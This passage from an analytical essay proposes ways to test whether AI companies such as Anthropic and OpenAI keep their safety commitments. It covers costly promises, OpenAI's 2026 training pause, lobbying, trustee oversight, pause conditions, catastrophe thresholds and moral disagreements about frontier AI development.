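Several matching revisions would be more convincing than one. If a rival's next revision has an even chance of moving in the same direction as Anthropic's by accident, one match would mean very little, but five in a row would happen by accident only about 3% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if one new law caused several of the revisions.

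### Promises that cost something

We learn little about a company from its promises until keeping them would lose it revenue or delay a release. Researchers could list each company's promises, find when each would first have had one of those effects, and check whether the company kept, changed or broke it. Critics should expect Anthropic to relax its promises shortly before that point, as it did with the security rule on insiders in May 2025. Defenders should expect to find sales it gave up or models it released late to keep its promises.

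The promise also has to be specific enough to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI nevertheless provided one of the best recent cases. On 7 August 2026 it decided that its upcoming Astra models might have reached the critical level for hacking, at which its policy requires safeguards even during development. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays". However, the attack on Hugging Face had just exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems, which it would have had to repair regardless of its promises. Companies can also blame an ordinary engineering delay on safety. Internal records of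 when and why they decided to wait would help distinguish these explanations.

The pause is also relevant to a common defence of Anthropic, that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this. OpenAI did slow down by itself, at least briefly, and in November its best public model roughly tied with Anthropic's. A company can evidently survive a short pause, though this does not show that it could survive a year-long one.

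### Lobbying and the trustees

Researchers could test the charge that Anthropic privately weakens the laws it supports in public by collecting its draft bills and letters to legislators. Raters who did not know which company had written them would mark each request as strengthening or weakening the bill, and someone else would compare the ratings with the company's public statements at the time. The critics should expect the private requests to be weaker than the public statements, while Amodei should expect them to be at least as strong. He could begin by publishing the tougher draft of SB 53 that he says Anthropic wrote.

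Leaked documents are a poor sample for this purpose, because people tend to leak what embarrasses a company. A request that weakens a bill may also be necessary to pass it, so the researchers would need to ask legislators whether the bill lacked the votes without the change. The Future of Life Institute did something similar on a small scale. It reported a gap between leaders' reassuring messages and their companies' conduct, including on legislation, at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and did not include Anthropic. But it had stopped collecting evidence four months before Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked.

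Anthropic has now published its trust agreement, but how the trustees use their powers remains an open question. If the trust is a real check, the trustees should eventually change an important decision against management's wishes, while the critics should expect this never to happen. Finding no such decision would not settle the matter, because executives may abandon a plan when they expect the trustees to object. Anthropic could keep management's original proposal, the trustees' response and the final decision, and publish all three after two years. The most revealing case would be a Risk Report that justifies going ahead mainly because rivals are just as dangerous, since the trustees would have to approve it.

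The same test would work at OpenAI. Its executives can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of its board can reverse their decisions. Outsiders could look for a case in which the committee reversed one.

### What people say would change their minds

Few people on either side have named a result that would make them give up their position. The Future of Life Institute comes fairly close by recommending that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause, replace vague danger thresholds with numbers and limit military use more strictly. Anyone could check whether Anthropic's next policy makes these changes, but they would not satisfy critics who think the company should stop building frontier models altogether.

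Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said that they would support a pause or slowdown under some conditions. According to the institute, these included that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, act at the same time and on identical terms that others could verify. None of the three had specified what should trigger a pause, what should end it or who would decide. Amodei asked for less in September, when he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree first. He still did not name a test result that would make Anthropic pause alone, so nobody could show that the company had ignored one.

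Some critics have changed their minds or conceded a point. GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's new policy, because dropping the promise made it more likely that the company would release models with unacceptable risks. It later softened its view and stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the same change but said it was good that the original policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own.

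A more useful commitment from either side would include a number and a date. A critic could agree to trust Anthropic's promises more if, by the end of 2027, the company had held back a finished model for three months while a rival was close behind. A defender could agree to trust them less if, by the same date, Anthropic had loosened two more promises just before they became hard to keep.

### What no data will settle

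Companies and legislators have set very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. California's law and Anthropic's framework for complying with it set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm at each threshold, but no experiment can show which threshold is right, or whether a 1% chance of crossing it is acceptable.

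People who agree on the size of a risk can also disagree about who may impose it. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of human extinction is 10% without a given safety lab and 8% with it. One person might support the lab because it lowers the risk. Another might think nobody may help build something with an 8% chance of killing people who never agreed to it, even if others would build something more dangerous. Joe Carlsmith took both views seriously when he joined Anthropic.

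Whether being safer than a rival justifies building the technology depends partly on how much safer the lab is, which is a factual question. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic the highest overall score in July, 2.66 against OpenAI's 2.28 on a scale where 4 is an A. Both got a D+ for their plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that several of the panel's members have strong concerns about advanced AI, so a different panel might give higher scores. Even perfect measurements would leave the moral question open, because a company that adds only a small risk to a large existing one is still adding risk.

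Military use raises the same problem. According to the institute, an interviewer pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision. Investigators could establish what Claude did, but not whether a human decision is enough to make such use acceptable.

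Asking two people what they would think if the facts were different can show which kind of disagreement they are having. If a critic would still want Anthropic to close after learning that it had halved the risk of extinction, or a defender would still want it to continue after learning that it had doubled the risk, that person is not really arguing about acceleration.
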